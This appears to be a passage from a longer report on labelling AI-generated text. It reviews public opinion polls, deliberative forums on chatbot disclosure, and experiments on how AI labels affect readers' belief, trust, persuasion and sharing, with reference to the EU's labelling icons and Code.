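Pew instead asked people how they expected to react if they later learned that AI had been involved. After a campaign speech they had liked, 71% would think less of the candidate. After a useful news article, 56% would feel less confident about what they had learned. The figures were 49% for a painting and 38% for a song. So AI involvement can matter more to people in text than in pictures, at least when someone is asking for their vote or informing them. Expected reactions are a poor guide to real ones, though, and the experiment in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does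 Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) is a reason not to take these answers literally.

There is less evidence about books. *Readers Want AI Disclosure*, a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, gives results from a YouGov poll of readers that Black Château Enterprises commissioned. It reports that 14% didn't care whether an author had used AI, and 20% wanted disclosure if AI had written more than a tenth of the book. A watermark detector might be able to tell whether a long novel passes that threshold, but not a short story.

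None of these polls asked whether an email or a student's essay should carry a label. Labeling those texts would intrude most on ordinary people, so it would be risky to apply the figures about newspapers and politicians to them.

### Support when a narrower rule is on offer

The answers a poll offers can affect how much support it finds for disclosure. In 2026, Verasight asked whether a campaign that uses AI to "write, edit, or generate campaign messages" should have to disclose this. People could choose "always" (74%), only for images, video or audio (10%), only for misleading content (8%), or "no". A plain yes-or-no question might have produced over 90% in favour, because people who chose the two narrower rules could have answered yes.

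Only that tenth wanted to leave text out, as California's legislators did, so the result doesn't suggest that Americans think written messages are unimportant.

The questions in the four polls don't mention any drawbacks of labels, so respondents didn't have to weigh a label against the risk that a detector would wrongly accuse someone, or against the privacy of a person who writes with AI in a second language. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's 2023 surveys, but OpenAI asked about detection and false accusations separately, so the results can't show how many people would give up detection to avoid false accusations.

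A pollster could cheaply test whether support for marking AI text changes when people learn that detection software makes mistakes. A random half of the sample would answer a question about marking AI text so that software can detect it. The other half would answer the same question with an added sentence saying that such software sometimes flags text that a person wrote. If support were 75% in one half and 65% in the other, with 500 people in each, the difference would be about three and a half times the standard error, too large to attribute to chance. A third group could hear about both this drawback and a benefit, because mentioning either one alone would slant the question equally.

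Support for labels also doesn't imply trust in them. In May 2024, YouGov (2024) found that 48% of Britons would distrust the accuracy of AI labels on social media and 19% would trust it. Most people were giving an opinion about something they had rarely seen. More people have seen labels since then, but even in 2025 only 28% of people in the Reuters Institute's six countries saw AI labels on news at least weekly, and in the UK 6% saw them daily.

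### Who would have to do the disclosing

Most people who want AI text labeled would have no AI use of their own to disclose. In August 2025, 60% of American adults told YouGov that they never used AI to help them write, and only 19% did so at least once a month. Among those who used it, 18% had it write whole documents or messages that they edited before sending, and 8% had sent such documents unedited. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found that by April 2026, 20% had used AI to write an email, while 52% hadn't and wouldn't consider it.

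It would therefore help to know whether people who write with AI are less keen on disclosure than people who don't. A pollster who asked about both AI use and disclosure could easily publish the comparison.

People who use AI don't always disclose it. In a YouGov poll of 1,126 American citizens in June 2026, 11% said they had submitted AI-produced work as their own, including 21% of adults under 30. In the same poll, 9% said they had hidden how much they use AI from a partner or family member, including 28% of people who use AI several times a day. The true figures are probably higher, since some people won't admit this to a pollster.

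These people aren't necessarily hypocrites. They may think that a newspaper owes its readers disclosure but that they don't owe it to a spouse, and some may have worked for employers who didn't care. But the figures suggest that a rule relying on people to declare their own AI use would miss much of it.

### What 1,545 people decided about chatbots

An ordinary poll records what people think before they have considered the drawbacks. James Fishkin's deliberative poll tries to find out what they would think afterwards. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has run several deliberative polls on AI with Meta. *Meta Community Forum* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the one that covered disclosure most thoroughly.

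The deliberation took place online over a weekend in October 2023, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They discussed 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. An automated moderator managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet people to talk. A control group of another 1,108 people filled in the same two surveys but did not deliberate.

One topic was how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a bot. The percentages show support before and after the weekend:

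| When to tell users | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every reply | 28 → 27 | 20 → 12 | 22 → 6 | 34 → 19 |
| Every few questions | 19 → 22 | 27 → 35 | 29 → 43 | 27 → 37 |
| When they first register | 37 → 43 | 47 → 49 | 39 → 45 | 30 → 39 |
| Never, since users should assume it | 12 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 5 → 5 | 6 → 3 |

Before the discussion, a notice with every reply was the most popular option among Americans, but afterwards it was a distant third. Participants had moved towards less frequent notices, probably because a constant reminder is tiresome and people soon stop reading it. Support for never telling users stayed very low or fell, so they had not turned against disclosure.

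Discussion made participants stricter on another issue, chatbots using people's past conversations without informing them. Opposition rose in all four countries, from 36% to 52% in the United States. These results suggest that, given time, people distinguish between information they need and notices they can do without. A poll that asks only whether they favour labels can't show that distinction.

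The forum is limited evidence of what people want for AI text, because a person talking to a chatbot already has some idea of what they are talking to, while a person reading an article about lead in the town's water may have no idea what wrote it. The table suggests how opinions on labels might change, but not what they would end up being.

### Later forums

A deliberation in Taiwan dealt more directly with published content. On 23 March 2024, the Ministry of Digital Affairs and two universities brought together 447 citizens online to discuss false information, deepfakes and the duties of large platforms, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. Afterwards, 85.3% agreed that large platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity, down 3.2 points from before the discussion, and 85.5% wanted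 heavy fines for platforms that harmed it by misusing AI, down 4.4 points. These figures come from Scrapbox notes quoting the ministry's results.

Discussion sometimes changes opinions little. Chang and colleagues argue that the opinions people keep after hearing the counterarguments deserve attention too. In Taiwan, participants also favoured digital signatures for advertising and other paid influence, according to a conversation published by SayIt (2024). A signature shows who is responsible for a message, whether or not AI wrote it, so this preference suggests more concern with responsibility for a text than with how it was produced.

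Other forums have turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks for people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes Meta's October 2024 forum, where nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed consent, transparency and how human an agent should seem. In November 2025, 503 people from India and the United States joined a forum organised with six companies. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they consistently prioritised knowing when they were dealing with an agent, but gives no percentages. Stanford's American deliberation of October 2025 concerned algorithms that make decisions about people, not generative AI.

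None of these exercises appears to have covered what error rate is acceptable in a text detector or who should be able to use one. They therefore provide no evidence of considered public opinion on two of the most contested choices about AI text.

### Whether volunteers can speak for everyone

Fewer than one in ten of the people interviewed for Meta's 2023 forum, a weekend of discussion about chatbots, took part. YouGov interviewed over 16,000 people, and about 5,500 were interested. The organisers invited almost 4,000 of those, and 1,545 took part. They may well have been more curious about technology, or more patient, than those who didn't.

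The organisers weighted the results so that age, gender and education matched each country's population, and they compared participants' opinions with those of the control group. Both steps help, but neither fully answers the objection. The control group also consisted of people who had expressed interest, so the comparison can't show how the uninterested majority differs. About two thirds of the German participants held the Abitur, the university entrance certificate, compared with a much smaller share of German adults. Weighting the results afterwards can give participants without the Abitur more influence on the final percentages, but it doesn't change who took part in the discussions.

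Sample size is a lesser problem. With 393 American participants, the margin of error is about 5 points before allowing for the weighting, and support for putting a notice on every reply fell by almost three times that much. Sample size matters more for small groups. If 20 of the Americans wrote mostly in a second language, the margin for that group would be about 22 points.

Ordinary polls also suffer from self-selection, though less than public forums do. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling, while YouGov draws on people who signed up to take surveys. Pollsters can reach people who would never attend a forum, and can ask the same question every year to see whether opinion is changing.

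### Who writes the briefing

Whoever sets a forum's agenda can influence the result without falsifying anything. Meta, which makes chatbots, chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. The share of participants who thought that AI had a positive impact rose in every country, by between 4 and 9 points. A sceptic might suspect that Meta had paid for a weekend event that gently persuaded participants to view AI more favourably.

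Some of the results count against that suspicion. Agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States, and an advertiser would not aim for that result. An advisory committee checked the briefing materials. For the 2025 forum, the reviewers included two non-profits, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which is not a neutral judge because it helped to run the Meta forums, judged that they were feasible and led to informed discussion.

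If opinions change among participants but not in a control group that received no briefing, the cause could be either the discussion or a slanted briefing. Organisers could separate the two by giving another group the briefing without the discussion. They could also have a critic of the sponsor write a second version of the briefing and see whether it leads to different conclusions.

Reviewers can correct a biased answer more easily than a question that was never asked, and an AI company that sponsors a forum has little reason to ask whether it should open its text detector to the public. The sponsor also decides what to do with the results, and Meta's summary of the 2025 forum lists no product decision that followed from it. Defenders of such forums see them as a way to bring far more people into decisions that companies would otherwise make alone, a case made in Tech Policy Press' *Let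 the Public Govern AI*. That argument is fair for questions about how chatbots should behave, but a parliament or regulator would be a better host when the rule would bind the sponsor.

Another objection is that people who have spent a weekend with experts no longer resemble the public. Fishkin would accept this, since the forum's purpose is to estimate what the public would think if everyone had the same chance to learn. That estimate can inform a decision, but it doesn't show that voters will accept the decision. If a forum and a poll give different results on labels, a government has to explain to people who didn't attend why the participants changed their minds.

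### A deliberation on AI text

Asking a panel whether it favours transparency would produce an easy yes. A useful deliberation would give people choices in which they have to lose something, and describe the losses in numbers of people. It might ask:

- A school has 10,000 short essays, of which a chatbot wrote 1,000. Should it use a setting that catches about 690 of them and wrongly flags about 90 honest students, or one that catches 175 and wrongly flags one?
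- Would the answer change if the school only had a conversation with each student, or if it expelled them?
- If a school may use a detector, should an accused student be able to use it too, given that wider access makes the watermark somewhat easier to remove?
- Should a newspaper say that AI wrote an article after an editor has checked the facts? Should it say so if AI only translated the article?
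- Should a reader who finds a watermark in a nurse's translated letter be free to publish the fact?

The numbers in the first question come from a simplified watermark. A real panel would need measured error rates for texts of several lengths and for different groups of writers. It would also need to know how easily people can remove a watermark, how labels affect readers' trust, and what the rules would cost a small publisher. The briefing should also list the cases that pose almost no dilemma, such as long, unaltered essays, so that participants don't spend long on them.

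AI companies hold much of this information and don't have to publish it. But independent researchers have access to the detectors under the EU Code, so they could measure how often the detectors mistake essays known to have been written without AI for AI text, and give the results to the organisers before the panel met.

Random selection would bring in few second-language writers, so organisers could recruit an extra 100 and report their views separately. The larger sample would reduce the margin of error for that group to about 10 points, and weighting would keep them from counting for more than their share in the overall result. Students who have been falsely accused and teachers who have caught cheats could give evidence alongside the engineers.

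A citizens' panel on AI text would work better over two weekends than one. At the first, participants would say what they wanted, such as a label on every AI-written review or a detector that almost never accuses an honest person. Engineers would then have a few weeks to work out which of these wishes are feasible together, and at what length of text. At the second weekend, participants would choose among the feasible combinations. The European Commission already convenes panels of randomly selected citizens on other subjects, including one on virtual worlds in 2023. To affect the next version of the EU Code, a panel on AI text would have to report before the Code's review, which is due by 2028.

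## What labels do to readers and writers

People who want labels on AI text may hope labels will help readers spot false claims, make them harder to persuade, or let them know where a text came from. To find out whether labels do any of this, researchers have to show some people a text with a label, show others the same text without one, and compare their reactions. Consulting a citizens' panel or improving watermarks would not provide this evidence.

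### Belief and persuasion

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments of this kind with nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States. In the first, Americans rated 16 news headlines that looked like Facebook posts. Half were true and half false, and ChatGPT had written half of each. Some participants saw the words "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on ChatGPT's headlines, some saw a "false" label on the false ones, and some saw no labels.

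The AI label lowered headlines' accuracy ratings by about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for the "false" label, so readers didn't take "AI" to mean "false". But ratings fell about as much for true headlines as for false ones, so the label didn't help people tell them apart. Ratings also fell when the researchers put the AI label on headlines that people had written. Participants who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the human ones, so poor writing doesn't explain the drop.

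Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a label on a whole article with a more representative sample, 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence naming ChatGPT as the author. These readers thought the article slightly less accurate and were slightly less interested in the policy, but they supported it as much as the other readers did.

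Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford University looked more closely at persuasion in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

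Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label, and the 95% confidence interval allows for a reduction of at most about 1.7 points. About 95% of participants who saw the label believed it, so few had overlooked or doubted it.

| Experiment | Perceived accuracy with an AI label | Sharing or interest | Support for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
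| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | 0.21 lower on a 6-point scale | Sharing 0.12 lower, which could be chance | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.16 lower on a 5-point scale | Interest 0.10 lower on a 4-point scale | No significant change |
| Gallegos and colleagues | No significant change | No significant change in sharing | No significant change |

In the persuasion study, nearly all readers knew who wrote the argument, and the label did not make it any less persuasive. That should disappoint anyone who wants labels to protect voters from AI propaganda, but it can satisfy someone who only wants voters to know who wrote what they read.

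The result may not hold for every label. The label in the experiment called the AI model an "expert", which the EU icons don't do. The researchers also chose policies on which few people had firm views. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them, especially compared with arguments they thought a human expert had written. But a labelling law wouldn't put "written by a human expert" on everything else, so the comparison with unlabelled text is more useful.

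The evidence on belief is also mixed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises an experiment by Li and Yang, in which labels on articles had no significant effect on perceived accuracy or credibility. Some readers may even trust a text more because of the label. The Debrief, reporting on a study of science content, warns that people can treat a link with AI as a sign of credibility. The best estimate is still a small average loss of belief, because the British sample represents the public better than the volunteer panels most researchers use.

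### Trust in the writer

Readers may accept a text and still think less of the person who wrote it. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. They tested work ranging from messages and data analysis to art, and people ranging from supervisors to professors. The result was consistent across 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants, according to University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. For example, clients' trust in a graphic designer who admitted using AI fell by about 20%.

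Disclosing AI use reduced trust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even further when somebody else revealed the writer's AI use.

A watermark detector lets someone other than the writer reveal that AI was used. If a news site reveals the watermark in a nurse's letter, the nurse may lose more trust than if the letter had said "translated with Claude". But the nurse may not know that the letter carries a watermark.

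Writers who know they used AI have a reason not to disclose it. Suppose disclosure lowers readers' trust in a writer by 10 points and being found out lowers it by 20. Staying silent then loses less trust on average if the chance of discovery is below 50%. These numbers are invented, but that chance is probably low for most writers while few people can use the detectors, so writers who disclose are sure to lose trust that silent writers usually keep.

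News organisations face a milder version of this problem. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes a study in which ten newsrooms in Brazil, Switzerland and the United States put disclosures on real articles that a journalist had reviewed. Of the readers who answered a survey about the disclosures, 42% said they were less likely to trust the story and 30% said they were more likely to. Readers with strong feelings about AI were probably more inclined to answer, and about 80% of respondents had a university degree, so these percentages don't represent the public.

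Controlled tests on a broader group of Americans gave less negative results. People who saw that a newsroom had used AI to analyse documents or transcribe interviews trusted it slightly less. The drops for AI first drafts and summaries were small enough to be due to chance, and translation made almost no difference. The nurse might find this somewhat reassuring, although readers may judge a newsroom's translation differently from a private person's.

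Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon found in an experiment on full news articles that people can also distrust a labelled article without thinking it inaccurate. The loss of trust shrank greatly when the article listed the sources the AI had used, according to Altay and Gilardi. Unlike the label alone, a list of sources gives readers something they can check.

### Sharing

If labels discouraged people from sharing AI text, they might slow the spread of falsehoods even if they changed few minds. There is little evidence that labels discourage sharing. Altay and Gilardi found a small drop in willingness to share that could have been due to chance, and Gallegos and colleagues found no significant drop. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment that did find a significant drop, but only for political news.

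These are answers to questions about what people would share. Evidence of what they actually do comes mostly from pictures and video. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok, but creators had chosen which posts to label, so the two groups of posts may have differed in other ways. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent studies reporting that engagement can fall when content carries an AI label. That would give creators a reason not to label their posts.

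### Text without a label

Labels may also change how people read unlabelled text. When fact-checkers mark some false stories as false, readers can believe the unmarked ones more, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain how the labelling works.

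AI labels could lead readers to mistakenly assume that an unlabelled text is true, or that a person wrote it. Altay and Gilardi tested for the first assumption by labelling only half of ChatGPT's headlines for some participants. Ratings of the unlabelled headlines didn't change significantly. The experiment didn't show whether participants thought people had written them.

There is some evidence of the second mistake for pictures. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed German participants Instagram-style posts. After seeing labelled images, participants thought unlabelled ones were slightly more authentic. This effect was about a fifth as large as the label's effect on labelled images, but it could add up if most of what people see has no label.

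The EU's editorial exemption makes such mistakes about text likely. If AI wrote 40 of 100 articles and editors checked 30 of those, only 10 would carry a label. A reader who assumed that people wrote the other 90 would be wrong about 30 of them. A reader who had never heard of labels might have been more careful. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of people who saw no label thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure.

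Missing labels add to the problem. Around the time the EU duties began, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined posts on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified in posts on sensitive subjects. When the researchers uploaded AI content with standard provenance signals, the platforms labelled 61% of it. This is some of the best evidence from the period, but it covers images and video, and it measures how often labels appear, not how readers react to them. Platforms would probably miss a larger share of AI text, because it has no metadata for their software to read.

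### The wording of the label

Researchers distinguish process labels, such as "made with AI", which describe how someone produced a text, from harm labels, such as "misleading", which judge what it might do to readers. A text can warrant one label without the other, since AI can help produce an accurate article and a person can type a lie.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared labels that only mention AI with labels that mention harm. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews research on labels, reports that both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. The AI-only labels had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post, and the harm labels were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Altay and Gilardi likewise recommend labelling false AI content as false. But someone has to check the facts before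 applying such a label, and a watermark detector can't do that.

The wording of a label also affects how people interpret it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* summarises research in which people correctly linked "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with AI, but took "manipulated" on its own to mean that someone intended to mislead them. The AI Act uses the term "manipulated", while the EU icon uses the milder "modified", which seems sensible for an article that AI has only rewritten.

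Explaining the label can remove much of the penalty. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. The label had no significant effect on participants who were told that a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, or that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. Among those told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, ratings fell about as much as with no explanation. People who see an AI label without an explanation apparently assume that AI did everything.

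When European law requires publishers to label AI text, readers can often reasonably assume that nobody properly checked it, because the law exempts properly checked articles. But readers may assume the same about publishers who check an AI-written article and label it anyway, so these publishers have the most to gain from a fuller note that mentions the check.

How much detail a disclosure should give is less clear. In one of the Trusting News tests, readers had more confidence in a newsroom when its disclosure explained how and why it had used AI and said that a person had reviewed the result. They still had the most confidence when there was no disclosure or when a label said the newsroom hadn't used AI.

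Prajod and colleagues found the reverse when they had forty people read short articles from an invented news outlet. A one-line disclosure left trust unchanged, while a detailed one lowered both trust and the share of readers who would subscribe. About two thirds still preferred the detailed version. The sample is too small to overturn the other results, but both studies suggest that people want this information even though it makes them more uneasy.

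Participants in the smaller study were also more likely to look up an article's source after either kind of disclosure. The researchers treat this partly as a sign of lower trust, but careful readers should check sources, and a label is more useful if it leads people to check a claim rather than only doubt it.

### Tests of the EU icon

The AI Office tested whether people noticed, recognised, understood and trusted an icon, and how authentic the content seemed to them. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, people noticed all the designs well, but versions with an explicit word were significantly more noticeable and clearer. Participants said the word made it less ambiguous what AI had done. The tests led to the words on two of the three EU icons, but the EU Code only encourages publishers to add such a word, so they may use the letters "AI" alone.

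Placement also affects whether readers notice a label. In a Trusting News test, more than 80% of people noticed a disclosure at the bottom of an article or in the sidebar, while 44% noticed one that appeared only when they moved the cursor over it. For translated articles, that figure fell to 26%. These results support the Code's rule that readers must be able to recognise a label without clicking on anything.

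The Code commits to publishing the findings and methods of the icon tests, but it doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement. It also doesn't report whether an icon made people doubt accurate text, the main risk other researchers have found. A reader can notice and understand the icon and still wrongly conclude that the figures for lead in the water are unreliable.

### From six minutes to several years

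Half the participants in each of Altay and Gilardi's experiments finished within about six minutes. Wang and colleagues showed each person one article, once, and acknowledge that repeated labels may work differently. Someone who sees the EU icon every day for three years may stop noticing it, or may learn from experience how reliable labelled articles are. The penalty should shrink if those articles keep turning out to be accurate, but it could grow if only careless websites use the icon.

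Labels may hurt an article's credibility less when readers know more about AI. Wang and colleagues had half their participants read an introduction to generative AI before the article. Their results imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among those participants and about 0.24 points among the rest. Most Britons know far more about AI now than in mid-2024, so the effect may already be smaller. But in an article for the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann write that it is unclear whether the loss of trust in people who disclose AI use will fade.

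What people say in surveys can also differ from what they later do. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* describes a field experiment at the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The newspaper showed a random group of readers how hard it is to distinguish real images from AI ones. Their trust in news fell, including their trust in the newspaper itself. Yet they visited its website and app more often over the following days, and after five months the newspaper had kept 1.1% more of these subscribers, which reduced subscriber losses by about a third. A short survey would have recorded only the loss of trust. The experiment didn't test labels, but it suggests that readers' first reaction to a label may not predict their later behaviour.

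Short experiments such as online surveys also cannot measure how writers and publishers adapt to labelling. A newspaper that loses readers after labelling its AI articles might hire more reporters, check the articles so that they no longer need a label, or quietly break the rule. Each of these responses would change what readers could infer from a label.

A European newspaper could run a better test. For a year, it could voluntarily label its editor-checked AI articles but show the labels to only a random half of its subscribers. It could then compare how often the two groups opened the sources, cancelled their subscriptions, and mistook unlabelled AI articles for human-written ones.

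### Knowing the origin for its own sake

Even if a long trial confirmed that labels slightly reduce belief in accurate articles and do little to make a text less persuasive, people would still have to decide whether knowing a text's origin is valuable in itself.

Supporters of labels can point out that shoppers may want free-range eggs even if they can't taste the difference. Similarly, a reader may want to support human reporters, or may care whose words they are reading. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) summarises research which found that readers want to know about AI involvement regardless of how it affects their view of a text's accuracy or trustworthiness. On this view, some loss of trust is no argument against labels, because a publisher who hides a fact because readers would act on it is making their decision for them.

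The EU Code's recital on labels similarly treats them as a sign of a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. By that standard, researchers should judge a label by whether people notice and understand it, as the icon tests largely did.

Others think disclosure of a text's origin is worth requiring only if it helps people. A true label can mislead readers, for instance into thinking that nobody checked the article. If an article warns a town about lead in its water and the label makes readers even slightly less likely to believe it, some families could keep drinking the water. Readers might also like to know a reporter's politics or religion, but few people think newspapers should have to print those.

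Experiments can narrow this disagreement by testing whether readers trust labeled text less because they misunderstand the label or because they object to what AI did. If the penalty disappears once readers know exactly what AI did, as it largely did in Altay and Gilardi's second experiment, clearer wording can inform readers and preserve most of their trust. If readers understand that AI only translated the nurse's letter and still think less of the nurse, clearer wording won't help, and someone has to decide whether readers were entitled to know about the translation.
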